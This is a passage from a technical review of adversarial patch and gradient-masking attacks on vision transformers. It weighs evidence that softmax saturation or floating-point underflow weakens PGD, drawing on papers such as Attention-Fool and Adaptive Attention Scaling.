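A controlled experiment replaced the image with random token vectors whose components had mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Each query was the token multiplied by $-w$, and each key was the token multiplied by $w$. The attacker could change every component of one token by up to $\varepsilon$, and succeeded if at least 95% of the tokens gave that token an attention weight of 0.99 or more.

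Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every component is a strong attack here. On average, it raises the score that another token gives the attacked one by

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon\, w^2 \mu \sqrt{d}$$

With $\varepsilon$, $w$ and $\mu$ all equal to 1 and $d = 64$, the score rises by 8. The experiment agrees with the formula: the attacker needed a smaller $\varepsilon$ when $w$, $d$ or $\mu$ was larger. (A larger $w$ also spreads out the scores of the competing tokens, so the attacker doesn't keep the full benefit.)

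The mean matters because the queries cluster around $-w\mu$ and the keys around $w\mu$. When the clusters are far apart, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving the key in that direction raises its score with all of them. When $\mu = 0$, moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others.

Lovisotto and colleagues expected trained vision transformers to be vulnerable in the same way. Their attention heads have many dimensions, and their normalisation layers and biases can move the means away from zero. Training also enlarges the query and key matrices. In the first layer of ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, the largest singular value of the product of these matrices was 60.96, against 0.80 with random weights. In DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, it was 175.28. By the sixth layer, the values had fallen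 to 4.83 in ViT-B and 28.72 in DeiT-B.

The largest singular value does not predict the attack results well. DeiT-B has a larger value than ViT-B in each of the six layers, yet patches do less damage to it. The value also doesn't show whether repainting a patch can move a token in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Large singular values may hinder an attacker as well as help. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* connects them with saturation, so the same matrices that let a large change redirect attention could leave almost no gradient for a small one.

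### How small the attention gradient is

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two gradient paths through a head with the ratio

$$\left|\frac{(\nabla_X A)\,X}{A\,\mathbf{1}_X}\right|$$

where the rows of $X$ are the tokens, $A$ holds the attention weights and $\mathbf{1}_X$ is a matrix of ones with the shape of $X$. The numerator stands for the attention-weight path and the denominator for the value path. On one random photograph, the median over tokens and heads lay between 0.027 and 0.066 in the first six layers of five ViT and DeiT models. The attention-weight path was thus typically 15 to 37 times smaller, which Lovisotto and colleagues summarise as a factor of about 20.

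One photograph can't show how much the ratio varies between images. An appendix repeats the measurement on 100 images and all twelve layers. The table gives the average of the medians for four of these layers. T, S and B stand for the tiny, small and base model sizes.

| Layer | ViT-T | ViT-S | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
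| 6 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.469 | 0.249 | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.104 |

The standard errors are at most 0.014, so the small ratios in the early layers were not specific to the first photograph. In the last layer, however, the attention-weight path is only about 2 to 10 times smaller than the value path.

A median also doesn't reflect the size of the largest ratios. If 90 entries out of 100 have a ratio of 0.03 and the other ten have a ratio of 10, the median is 0.03, but the two paths are about equally large on average. Softmax with large scores tends to produce this pattern of many tiny slopes and a few steep ones.

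The formula may also miss how a patch draws attention, which is by changing the patch's own key. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so every entry of $A\,\mathbf{1}_X$ equals 1. This is the value path's response when every component of every token rises by the same amount. If the numerator refers to the same change, all the keys shift by the same vector, so each token's scores all change by the same amount and softmax cancels the shift. The ratio would then capture only changes in the queries.

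A calculation for a single patch gives a different picture of the bias. Suppose that only the patch token $p$ changes. In the first layer, the output of any other token $i$ then changes by

$$do_i = a_{ip}\big[\,dv_p + (v_p - o_i)\,ds_{ip}\,\big]$$

Inside the brackets, $dv_p$ comes from the value path and the rest from the attention-weight path. The weight $a_{ip}$ that token $i$ gives the patch multiplies both, so a weight of 0.001 shrinks both a thousandfold and leaves their relative size unchanged. A bias towards values is more plausible in later layers, where every token carries some information from the patch. A saturated head in those layers still passes on that information through the values but hardly responds to changes in the scores.

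Even a strong bias need not stop PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step. Over the 250 steps that Lovisotto and colleagues used, a pixel could move a total of almost four times the range from black to white. Once the patch has drawn some attention, the gradient for drawing more grows, but it is unclear how often PGD reaches that point.

### Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool

For one head, Attention-Fool maximises the average score that the $n$ tokens give to the patch:

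$$L_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_{jp}$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the patch's key is the average query divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so it pulls the key towards the middle of the query cluster. It contains no attention weights, so a saturated softmax in that head cannot shrink it. The gradient still has to pass back through all the earlier layers, including their softmaxes, to reach the pixels.

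Lovisotto and colleagues first scale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, so that heads with naturally large scores don't dominate. They then combine all heads and layers with a smooth maximum, $\log \sum e^{L}$, which gives more weight to those where the patch already scores highest. A second version of the loss counts only the score from the class token, an extra token that the model uses to make its decision. On classifiers, they add either version to the cross-entropy loss.

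*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) maximises attention weights instead of scores. Its loss adds up the weights that all tokens give to the patch in every head and layer. The gradient of this sum contains the softmax factor $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.001 when the patch's weight $a$ is 0.001. The gradient of Attention-Fool's sum of scores does not contain this factor, so Lovisotto and colleagues expected Patch-Fool's loss to suffer from the small gradients that theirs avoids.

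Patch-Fool differs in other ways too. It places the patch where the clean image draws the most attention in the fifth layer, and it updates its pixels with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. When the gradient of an attention loss points against the cross-entropy gradient, the attack removes the conflicting part.

That last step is essential. On DeiT-B with one patch, cross-entropy alone left 22.12% robust accuracy. Adding the attention loss without removing its conflicts with cross-entropy weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 63.46%. Removing the conflicts lowered it to 18.95%. Drawing attention to a patch doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer, so an attack that puts too much weight on attention can fail to cause one.

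### Results on image classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images. They placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one of the transformer's input patches, or 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. PGD started from random pixels and ran for 250 steps, with a step size that fell gradually from 8/255 to zero.

They also tried PGD with momentum, which follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. For a gradient-free comparison, they used Patch-RS, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sparse-RS*. This attack repaints random squares within the patch and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error.

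The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. ViT-B-384 takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, and the patch covers 0.17% of each image. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, so it has no attention to target.

| Attack | ResNet50 | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 |
| Patch-RS | 70.8 | 18.6 | 49.8 | 65.9 | 44.0 | 57.3 |
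| Patch-Fool's loss | – | 0.3 | 17.5 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 52.9 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| with all-token loss | – | 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 35.5 |
| with class-token loss | – | 0.3 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 33.7 |
| PGD with momentum, cross-entropy | 49.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| with all-token loss | – | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| with class-token loss | – | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

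Plain PGD clearly overstated the robustness of most of these transformers. On ViT-B, it left 135 of 1,000 images correctly classified, while the strongest attack left one. On DeiT-B, PGD left 360 and the strongest attack left 131.

The transformers also did worse than ResNet50 with the patch in the corner, but a corner patch harms a convolutional network less than a central one. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy under PGD with momentum from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the accuracy of ViT-B and DeiT-B changed little.

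### Whether small gradients explain the gain

Momentum alone accounts for most of the improvement on ViT-B. It lowers robust accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, more than three quarters of the total drop to 0.1%, while using the same cross-entropy loss and the same gradients, including their small attention component. It also helps against ResNet50, which has no attention, lowering accuracy from 41.5% to 31.1% with the patch in the centre. Much of plain PGD's weakness therefore seems to come from how it takes its steps. Momentum could still help with attention in particular, by letting a weak but steady gradient build up while larger, fluctuating ones cancel, but the experiments don't test this.

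Small gradients do not protect ViT-T. Its median ratio is below 0.05 from the second layer to the eighth, much like that of the more resistant models, yet its accuracy falls to 0.1% under plain PGD. An attacker can evidently do enough damage without a special method for changing attention.

Lovisotto and colleagues observe that the ViT models tend to have larger ratios than the DeiT models and also lose more accuracy, which fits their explanation. But the comparison covers only a few models, which also differ in training. If small attention gradients were the main obstacle, a loss that bypasses softmax should help most where the ratios are smallest. Yet ViT-B and DeiT-B have similar ratios in most layers, and without momentum the class-token loss gains 10.9 points on ViT-B but only 2.3 on DeiT-B.

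With momentum, the all-token loss weakens the attack on DeiT-B, raising accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. With the patch in the centre, accuracy rises more, from 20.9% to 28.5%. Applying the loss to a single layer gives erratic results. On ViT-B, targeting only the first layer reduces accuracy to 0.0%, but targeting only the second leaves it at 39.1%, although the two layers have almost the same ratio. On DeiT-B, none of the twelve single-layer versions does as well as cross-entropy alone.

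Scaling the queries and keys matters even more. Without scaling, the all-token loss left ViT-B with 81.7% accuracy, close to its 85.0% on clean images. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to losses that are no longer comparable across heads. The result also shows how easily the added loss term can divert the attack from causing errors.

The comparison with Patch-Fool's loss supports the small-gradient explanation less than Lovisotto and colleagues suggest. They fixed the patch's position, replaced Adam with PGD with momentum, and took the poor results as confirmation that losses on attention weights suffer from small gradients. But if the added loss's gradient had vanished, the attack should have performed about as well as cross-entropy with momentum, which left accuracy at 3.1% on ViT-B and 16.8% on DeiT-B. Instead, it left accuracy at 17.5% and 52.9%. The added loss was evidently strong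 enough to weaken the attack, as it was when Fu and colleagues ran theirs without conflict removal. Lovisotto and colleagues don't mention in their description of the comparison whether they included that step.

Attention-Fool also helped less when the attacker wanted a specific wrong class. Without momentum, plain cross-entropy reached the chosen class on ViT-B in 30.0% of cases, and adding either attention loss lowered this to about 20%. With momentum, the success rate barely changed. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses, and they tested only one target class. Still, if the softmax blocks gradients, it should do so whichever class the attacker wants.

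The Patch-RS results show no sign of masking either, since the attack did much worse than PGD on every model. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that random search is no substitute for gradients in exploiting attention. This comparison is a weak check for masking, though, because Patch-RS also trails gradient attacks on convolutional networks. Croce and colleagues gave it 10,000 tries per image, and it fooled a VGG network on 87.8% of images, against 98.3% for a gradient attack, and a ResNet on 79.5%, against 82.2%. But plain PGD beat Patch-RS by 36 points on ViT-B and by 16 on ResNet50, so the transformer's gradient was still very useful to the attack.

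Attention-Fool changes both the attacker's goal and the gradient, so its gains could come from either change or both. An attack that kept the cross-entropy loss and enlarged only the gradient through the attention weights would better isolate the gradient's effect.

### Object detection

The most striking results come from DETR, a detector that feeds a convolutional network's output into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make it miss objects in 100 photographs, using 1,000 PGD steps and a patch that covered less than 0.64% of each image. They ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the attack had to suppress detections elsewhere. They measured success by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted boxes match the real objects.

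DETR with a ResNet101 backbone had a clean score of 54.41. A 64 by 64 patch optimised with cross-entropy reduced it to 31.76, and adding an attention loss on the first transformer layer reduced it to 2.07. The attention loss alone reduced it to 2.05. Adding the attention loss helped less on the ResNet50 version, where the score fell from 34.91 to 21.03. With a 48 by 48 patch on that version, the attention loss alone did no better than cross-entropy.

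In a follow-up test, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image. The ResNet101 version's score recovered to 48.85 for the patch made with the attention loss but stayed at 33.35 for the one made with cross-entropy alone. The two patches therefore work differently, and the attention loss concentrates the attack in one token out of at least 625.

This is good evidence that attention is a weakness and that cross-entropy PGD failed to exploit it fully. It is less clear that small gradients caused the failure. In the DETR version that Lovisotto and colleagues measured on 100 images, the first of the six layers had the largest ratio, 0.208, so the attention gradient was least suppressed in the layer that the attack targeted. The loss may have worked so well because it gave the attacker a better intermediate goal, capturing attention, which is an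 effective way to hide objects far from the patch.

### The limits of the evidence

Lovisotto and colleagues (2022) restrict their claim to dot-product attention and expect other kinds to be less affected. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) gives a reason to expect this of deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few sampled keys, so a single token can't draw attention from every query. The 2022 experiments also assume an attacker who knows the whole model, uses a visible patch and does not choose its position.

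Results for patches may not carry over to small changes across a whole image. Fu and colleagues found that PGD with a limit of 0.003 per pixel hardly altered the attention maps of a small DeiT, whereas Patch-Fool altered them strongly. This fits the idea that PGD fails to exploit attention, but the changes to each pixel may also have been too small to affect the attention maps.

Another of their experiments limited how much the pixels inside one patch could change. With a limit of 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. With a limit of 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.50% and ResNet-50 kept 24.64%. A transformer that is easier to fool than a ResNet when the changes are large can thus be harder to fool when they are small, even when the attack targets attention.

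The figures are for image models from 2020 and 2021, and nobody appears to have repeated the path-ratio measurement on newer ones. Later work has reused the attack. For example, *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) adapts Attention-Fool to models that label every pixel.

The closest later measurement comes from training a small ViT, where Hoffmann and colleagues found that the first layer's query and key matrices received gradients roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than the value matrix did. Sharpening the softmax narrowed this gap, but should have widened it if saturation were the cause. Lovisotto and colleagues did not report how concentrated their models' attention weights were, so their small ratios may not come from saturation either.

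## The case that rounding errors in softmax hide the gradient

Saturation makes the true gradient small, and underflow can then round it to zero. Jain and Dutta (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that this underflow happens in the attention layers of vision transformers and is the fundamental cause of weak white-box attacks on these models. Other researchers had already established the effect for the softmax at a classifier's output.

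### Zero gradients at the output

Software usually computes a softmax by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit, so the largest exponential is $e^0 = 1$. If the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by $\Delta$, the runner-up's exponential is $e^{-\Delta}$. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the $\Delta$ at which this exponential rounds to zero in each common floating-point format.

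| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap at which $e^{-\Delta}$ underflows |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$ | 744.4 |

Beyond that gap, the computed probability is exactly 1 for the correct class and exactly 0 for every other class. This makes every coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient, $p_y - 1$ and each $p_i$, exactly zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) calls this a relative error of 100%. With a zero gradient, PGD leaves every pixel unchanged.

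Many failures occur at smaller gaps, and Yu and Xu attribute these to rounding. Suppose there are two classes and the gap is 20. The wrong class has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which a 32-bit number can represent. The correct class should have a probability just below 1, but 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores exactly 1. The coefficient $p_y - 1$ becomes zero, while the wrong class's coefficient stays nonzero. PGD then follows a gradient that raises the wrong logit but has no term for the correct one.

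Yu and Xu's remedy is to divide the logits by their own gap before computing the cross-entropy:

$$L(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(z/\Delta,\, y\big)$$

The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. After rescaling, the top two logits always differ by exactly 1, which is far too small a gap to cause underflow. One published CIFAR-10 defence, a ResNet-18 trained with neural level sets, had 79.12% robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.15% with the rescaled loss. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 39.77%, so the choice of loss explains nearly all of the gap between the cross-entropy and AutoAttack results.

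This model is an extreme case. The rescaled loss lowered robust accuracy by about 2 to 3 points for most of the other CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues attacked with changes of up to 8/255, and rounding may not be the reason. Rescaling also changes the gradient in exact arithmetic, because it changes how much each wrong class counts. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the third class supplies 12% of the total weight on wrong classes. Dividing the logits by 2, the gap between the largest two, raises that share to 27%. Spreading the weight over more of the wrong classes may itself make the attack stronger.

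Yu and colleagues derived the scaling factor that minimises their bound on the relative error and recomputed it before every step. The result never differed from that of the simpler loss by more than 0.2 points. This also suggests that once the gap is about 1, reducing the rounding error further gains an attacker almost nothing.

### Ballot classifiers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* found zero gradients in undefended networks. The networks classify 40-by-50-pixel images of ballot bubbles as filled or empty. One of them, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images. A linear classifier trained on the same images never gave a zero gradient at that step.

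The study traced one zero gradient by hand. The two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, so the smaller probability should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The 32-bit format can store a number this small only with reduced precision, and some software and hardware round it to zero. The computed probabilities were 1 and 0. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was not zero.

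The study replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits to avoid the output softmax. The table shows percentage accuracy under Auto-PGD for networks trained on a harder set of images, which included faint and ambiguous marks. CaiT and Twins are vision transformers.

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
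| ResNet-20 | logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | cross-entropy | 100 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| CaiT | logit difference | 100 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Twins | cross-entropy | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | logit difference | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy loss, the ResNet appears to become more robust when the attacker is allowed larger changes, and it still classifies 64.4% of images correctly when the attacker can replace the entire image. Using the logit difference as the loss removes this effect. Both transformers' accuracy falls to 0% under either loss, even though gradients must pass through many attention layers to reach the input. Attention might still weaken attacks limited to small changes, which comparing the losses would not reveal because both use the same attention gradients, but it does not block the attack the way the output softmax can.

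### From the output to every attention block

A transformer computes a softmax in every attention layer, and Jain and Dutta conjecture that this makes it inherently prone to gradient masking. They expect rounding errors in these layers to be worse than those in the output softmax because they think errors at intermediate layers grow as they pass through the network.

As evidence, they plotted the gap between the largest and second-largest attention scores in the twelve blocks of a ViT-B/16 they had trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The plot's horizontal axis extends to about 40 for the first block, 200 for the sixth and 1,000 for the twelfth. In 32-bit arithmetic, the second-largest weight underflows to zero at a gap of about 103, so the first block's gaps are too small to cause underflow, but some in the later blocks are large enough.

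Jain and Dutta then multiplied all the attention scores by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\lambda\, QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The experiment used a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The attack was 100 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255.

| Factor $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.71 | 66.78 |
| 1 | 87.43 | 61.10 |
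| 0.1 | 87.22 | 60.87 |
| 0.01 | 87.01 | 59.43 |
| 0.001 | 86.79 | 60.14 |
| 0.0001 | 86.23 | 60.23 |

The larger the scores, the more robust the model looked. The best single factor, 0.01, lowered robust accuracy by 1.67 points.

### Adaptive Attention Scaling

A single factor is unlikely to be ideal for all twelve blocks, and trying every combination of factors would take too much computation. Jain and Dutta's Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS) attack uses gradient ascent, in two stages, to find a separate factor for each block.

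In the first stage, AAS feeds clean training images to two versions of the network, one with the current factors and one with altered factors. It then compares the features $f_i$ and $f'_i$ that the two versions compute after each of the $m$ attention blocks:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert f'_i(x) - f_i(x)\rVert}{\lVert f'_i(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert}$$

Ten gradient steps per batch adjust the factors to increase this distance. AAS keeps each factor between $10^{-7}$ and 1, so it can shrink the scores but not enlarge them. In the second stage, the factors stay fixed and an ordinary attack such as PGD runs on the rescaled network. A thousand training images give nearly the same factors as the full set, and the whole attack takes about 5% longer than PGD alone.

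The distance is adapted from LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. Jain and Dutta reason that adversarially robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people, so maximising a perceptual distance should produce such gradients and overcome masking. This reasoning has a gap, because the formula compares two networks on the same image and includes neither the gradient at the pixels nor any measure of attack success. Maximising the distance finds the factors that change the network's features most.

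Choosing the factors by LPIPS distance nevertheless worked better than the alternatives Jain and Dutta tried, leaving 58.01% robust accuracy. Maximising cross-entropy left 60.13% and using a margin loss left 59.78%, and both attacks were weaker than the one with a uniform factor of 0.01. In the supplement, the changes LPIPS produces in the images also look less noisy than those from plain PGD.

The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the same CIFAR-10 model. GAMA uses a margin loss and, in its early steps, also pushes the model's output for the altered image away from its output for the original.

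| Attack | Original scores | One factor for all blocks | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.48 | 63.78 | 61.04 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.14 | 60.64 | 58.21 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 61.10 | 59.43 | 58.01 |
| CW loss | 59.98 | 58.13 | 57.73 |
| GAMA | 59.78 | 58.16 | 57.61 |

Clean accuracy was 87.43% with the original scores and 87.31% after AAS. AAS reduced accuracy under GAMA from 28.97% to 26.08% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.07% to 25.64% on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy under PGD by 1.65 points for Swin-T and 2.26 points for LeViT-256, two other transformers.

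Two results support the idea that large attention scores hinder attacks. The 2.25-point improvement with the CW loss cannot come from repairing the output softmax, because that loss does not use it. The attacks' results are also closer together after rescaling, with PGD and GAMA 0.40 points apart instead of 1.32, as one would expect if the loss had become easier to maximise.

Jain and Dutta tested the idea further by rescaling only some of the blocks. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they included more. Across networks with 8 to 20 blocks, the advantage of AAS over PGD grew with depth. Running PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap, so the gap was not merely due to too few steps.

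The advantage also grew with the permitted change, from 2.37 points at 4/255 to 7.55 at 16/255. Jain and Dutta expected this because they assume masking gets worse with distance from the original image. Underflow alone does not obviously explain the growth, but saturation does, because a slope that is correct at the original image becomes a worse guide as the attacker moves further away.

The most suggestive test let the attacker make much larger changes to each image. An adversarially trained model still classified some images correctly under 20 steps of PGD at 100/255, a change large enough to ruin most images. After AAS, accuracy fell to zero at about 60/255. A working attack should therefore succeed at 100/255, so PGD was failing on this model.

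The cause is less certain, because this PGD attack used cross-entropy and could also have failed at the output softmax. The step size may have limited the attack too. If it stayed at 2/255, a common choice for attacks of size 8/255, 20 steps could move a pixel at most 40/255 from its starting point.

### Which model the attack fooled

An attack on a modified copy of a model shows gradient masking only if its adversarial examples also fool the original model. When Athalye and colleagues replaced a defence's unusable derivative with a smooth one, they left the forward pass unchanged, so they were still attacking the defended model. AAS changes the forward pass, which means its second stage attacks a different network with slightly different predictions.

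Jain and Dutta appear to have measured robust accuracy on that rescaled network. They write in their supplement that they train a model, adjust its factors and then give "this model" to the attacker, who cannot change the factors. Their results for different attack sizes include a row with no perturbation, where the accuracy is 87.31%. This matches the clean accuracy of the rescaled network, while the original's is 87.43%. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports how the original network classifies the adversarial examples made on the rescaled one.

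The fall from 61.10% to 58.01% has two possible explanations. Rescaling may have revealed adversarial examples that also fool the original network, or it may have made the network less robust. The small loss of clean accuracy does not rule out the second explanation, because a network's decision boundaries can move closer to clean images without changing its predictions on them. Testing the original network on the adversarial images found for the rescaled one would show which explanation is right, and would take very little compute.

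Jain and Dutta ran AutoAttack without rescaling, which provides some of the missing information. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 of models adversarially trained in several ways. PGD-AT is the standard method. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training. XCiT-S12 is a smaller transformer with its own training recipe. The rows marked AAS-AT add Jain and Dutta's method, which rescales the scores during training.

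| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD after AAS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.14 | 59.12 | 54.24 | 53.14 |
| PGD-AT with AAS-AT | 85.32 | 58.12 | 57.78 | 56.61 |
| TRADES | 86.31 | 60.12 | 55.49 | 54.03 |
| TRADES with AAS-AT | 87.46 | 59.01 | 58.03 | 57.34 |
| TRADES and AWP | 86.21 | 60.48 | 56.84 | 56.03 |
| TRADES and AWP with AAS-AT | 87.10 | 59.78 | 58.41 | 57.73 |
| XCiT-S12 | 90.06 | 61.48 | 57.06 | 56.14 |
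| XCiT-S12 with AAS-AT | 90.78 | 59.94 | 57.84 | 57.42 |

PGD overestimates the robustness of the ordinary PGD-AT model by at least 5.98 points. But AutoAttack found the missing adversarial examples without rescaling the attention scores, and it found more of them than PGD did with AAS. The reported totals don't separate out the gradient-free Square Attack, but unless it found most of these examples, the model's ordinary gradients still led to them once the attack had better losses and step sizes. AAS remains useful as an approximation that takes less compute, since it came within 0.6 to 1.5 points of AutoAttack on the models without AAS-AT.

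The difference between PGD and AutoAttack is unusually large here, at 4.5 to 6.1 points for the models without AAS-AT. For most of the convolutional networks that Yu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the difference was between 2 and 3.5 points, although their PGD used momentum and a step size that shrank over time. Something may therefore be weakening plain PGD on these transformers. This does not happen with every transformer, since the difference was only 2.9 points for the adversarially trained ViT-B in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*.

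### Training with smaller scores

If attacks are too weak during adversarial training, the model learns from examples that are too easy. Jain and Dutta suggest that this is why vision transformers are hard to train adversarially and need measures such as gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update. In AAS-AT, most epochs are ordinary adversarial training, but at regular intervals one epoch updates the scaling factors instead of the weights. These factors then stay in the model.

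AAS-AT raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.47 points for PGD-AT and by 1.28 to 3.31 points for the other models in the table. On ImageNet-100, it gained 1.54 points with PGD-AT and 1.58 with TRADES. Three runs of TRADES with AAS-AT had a standard deviation of 0.16 points under AutoAttack, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Training took about 1% longer.

This is firmer evidence than the attack results, because every attack on an AAS-AT model uses the factors the model was trained with, apart from the further rescaling in the AAS column. PGD also became more reliable. Compared with AutoAttack, it overestimated the robustness of the PGD-AT model by 5.98 points, but by only 1.51 points after AAS-AT. The size of the attention scores evidently affects how well PGD works.

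The result does not show how smaller scores had their effect. They could have produced stronger attacks during training, as Jain and Dutta believe. But smaller scores could also have made attention smoother, which would help both the training and the later attacks even without any underflow.

### What underflow removes from an attention layer

Underflow in the output softmax makes the gradient of the loss zero at every pixel. Within attention, underflow removes only the contributions of tokens that already contributed almost nothing, because a token's contribution through the attention weights is the product of its weight, the difference between its value and the attention output, and the change in its score.

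In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax weight underflows to zero only when it falls to around $10^{-45}$. Suppose the value differs from the output by 10 and the score changes by 1,000 per unit of change in a pixel. Underflow then removes about $10^{-41}$ from the gradient. If the value path and the residual connection contribute 0.3, the sum rounds to the same 32-bit number with or without that amount, so PGD takes the same step.

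Rounding also makes little difference at smaller score gaps. Once the leading token's computed weight rounds to 1, the backward pass subtracts nearly equal numbers, which can leave an error of about one ten-millionth of the gradient reaching the attention weights. Large queries or keys would magnify this error, but the gradient through the values would normally still be larger.

Jain and Dutta's expectation that these rounding errors grow through the network is therefore doubtful. Earlier layers can enlarge a gradient as it passes back to the pixels, but they act on the surviving gradient as well as on the error. If each of twelve blocks loses a negligible term, the total loss is still very small.

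The argument is weaker for 16-bit numbers, whose smallest positive value is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With the same value difference and score change, the lost contribution could be as large as 0.0006. This might flip the sign at pixels where the other contributions nearly cancel, though probably only at a minority of them.

### Rounding or saturation

Shrinking the scores prevents underflow, but it also reduces saturation, which exists even in exact arithmetic. The two effects are hard to separate at score gaps such as those in the first block. For example, when two tokens' scores differ by 40, nothing underflows in 32-bit arithmetic, but the slope of the attention weight is only about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. AAS reduced the gaps in the plotted blocks to roughly 15 or less, which gives softmax usable slopes again for many inputs. Its success is therefore consistent with either underflow or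 saturation having hidden the gradient.

The uniform factors give a rough test of whether the attack benefits from avoiding underflow or from softer attention. A factor of 0.1 would reduce a gap of 1,000 to 100, just below the 32-bit underflow threshold. If underflow of the second-largest weight were the obstacle, this factor should achieve most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.23 points, and a further tenfold reduction lowered it by another 1.44, which suggests that the benefit comes from softer attention. On CIFAR-100, however, the factor of 0.1 achieved most of the improvement, 1.89 of 2.25 points. The test also assumes 32-bit numbers, and a 16-bit softmax underflows at much smaller gaps.

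A cleaner experiment would leave the model unchanged and repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic. Gaps between 103 and 744 would no longer cause underflow, but saturation would not change. Jain and Dutta do not report running this experiment.

Their results also suggest that this model may not depend much on sharp attention. Multiplying its scores by 0.0001 turns a gap of 1,000 into 0.1, so the leading token gets only 1.1 times the weight of the next. Each head then does little more than average the values, yet clean accuracy falls by just 1.2 points. Either attention was already spread out, in which case little was underflowing, or its sharpness hardly mattered to the predictions. In the second case, an attacker would gain little from redirecting attention.

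Multiplying the scores by 10 lowered clean accuracy more, by 1.7 points. Larger scores would not have affected heads that already put all their weight on one token, so many heads must have been unsaturated at the original scale. The histograms of very large gaps come from a different model, trained on larger images and without attacks, and may not apply to this one. Jain and Dutta attacked a normally trained ImageNet-100 model with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and rescaling lowered its accuracy under a version of Patch-Fool only from 71.36% to 69.12%.

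The factor of 10 still supports the more modest claim that sharper attention can make PGD less effective, since it raised accuracy under PGD by 5.68 points with the same weights. Saturation could be masking the gradient, or the sharper model could actually be more robust.

### Underflow in position biases

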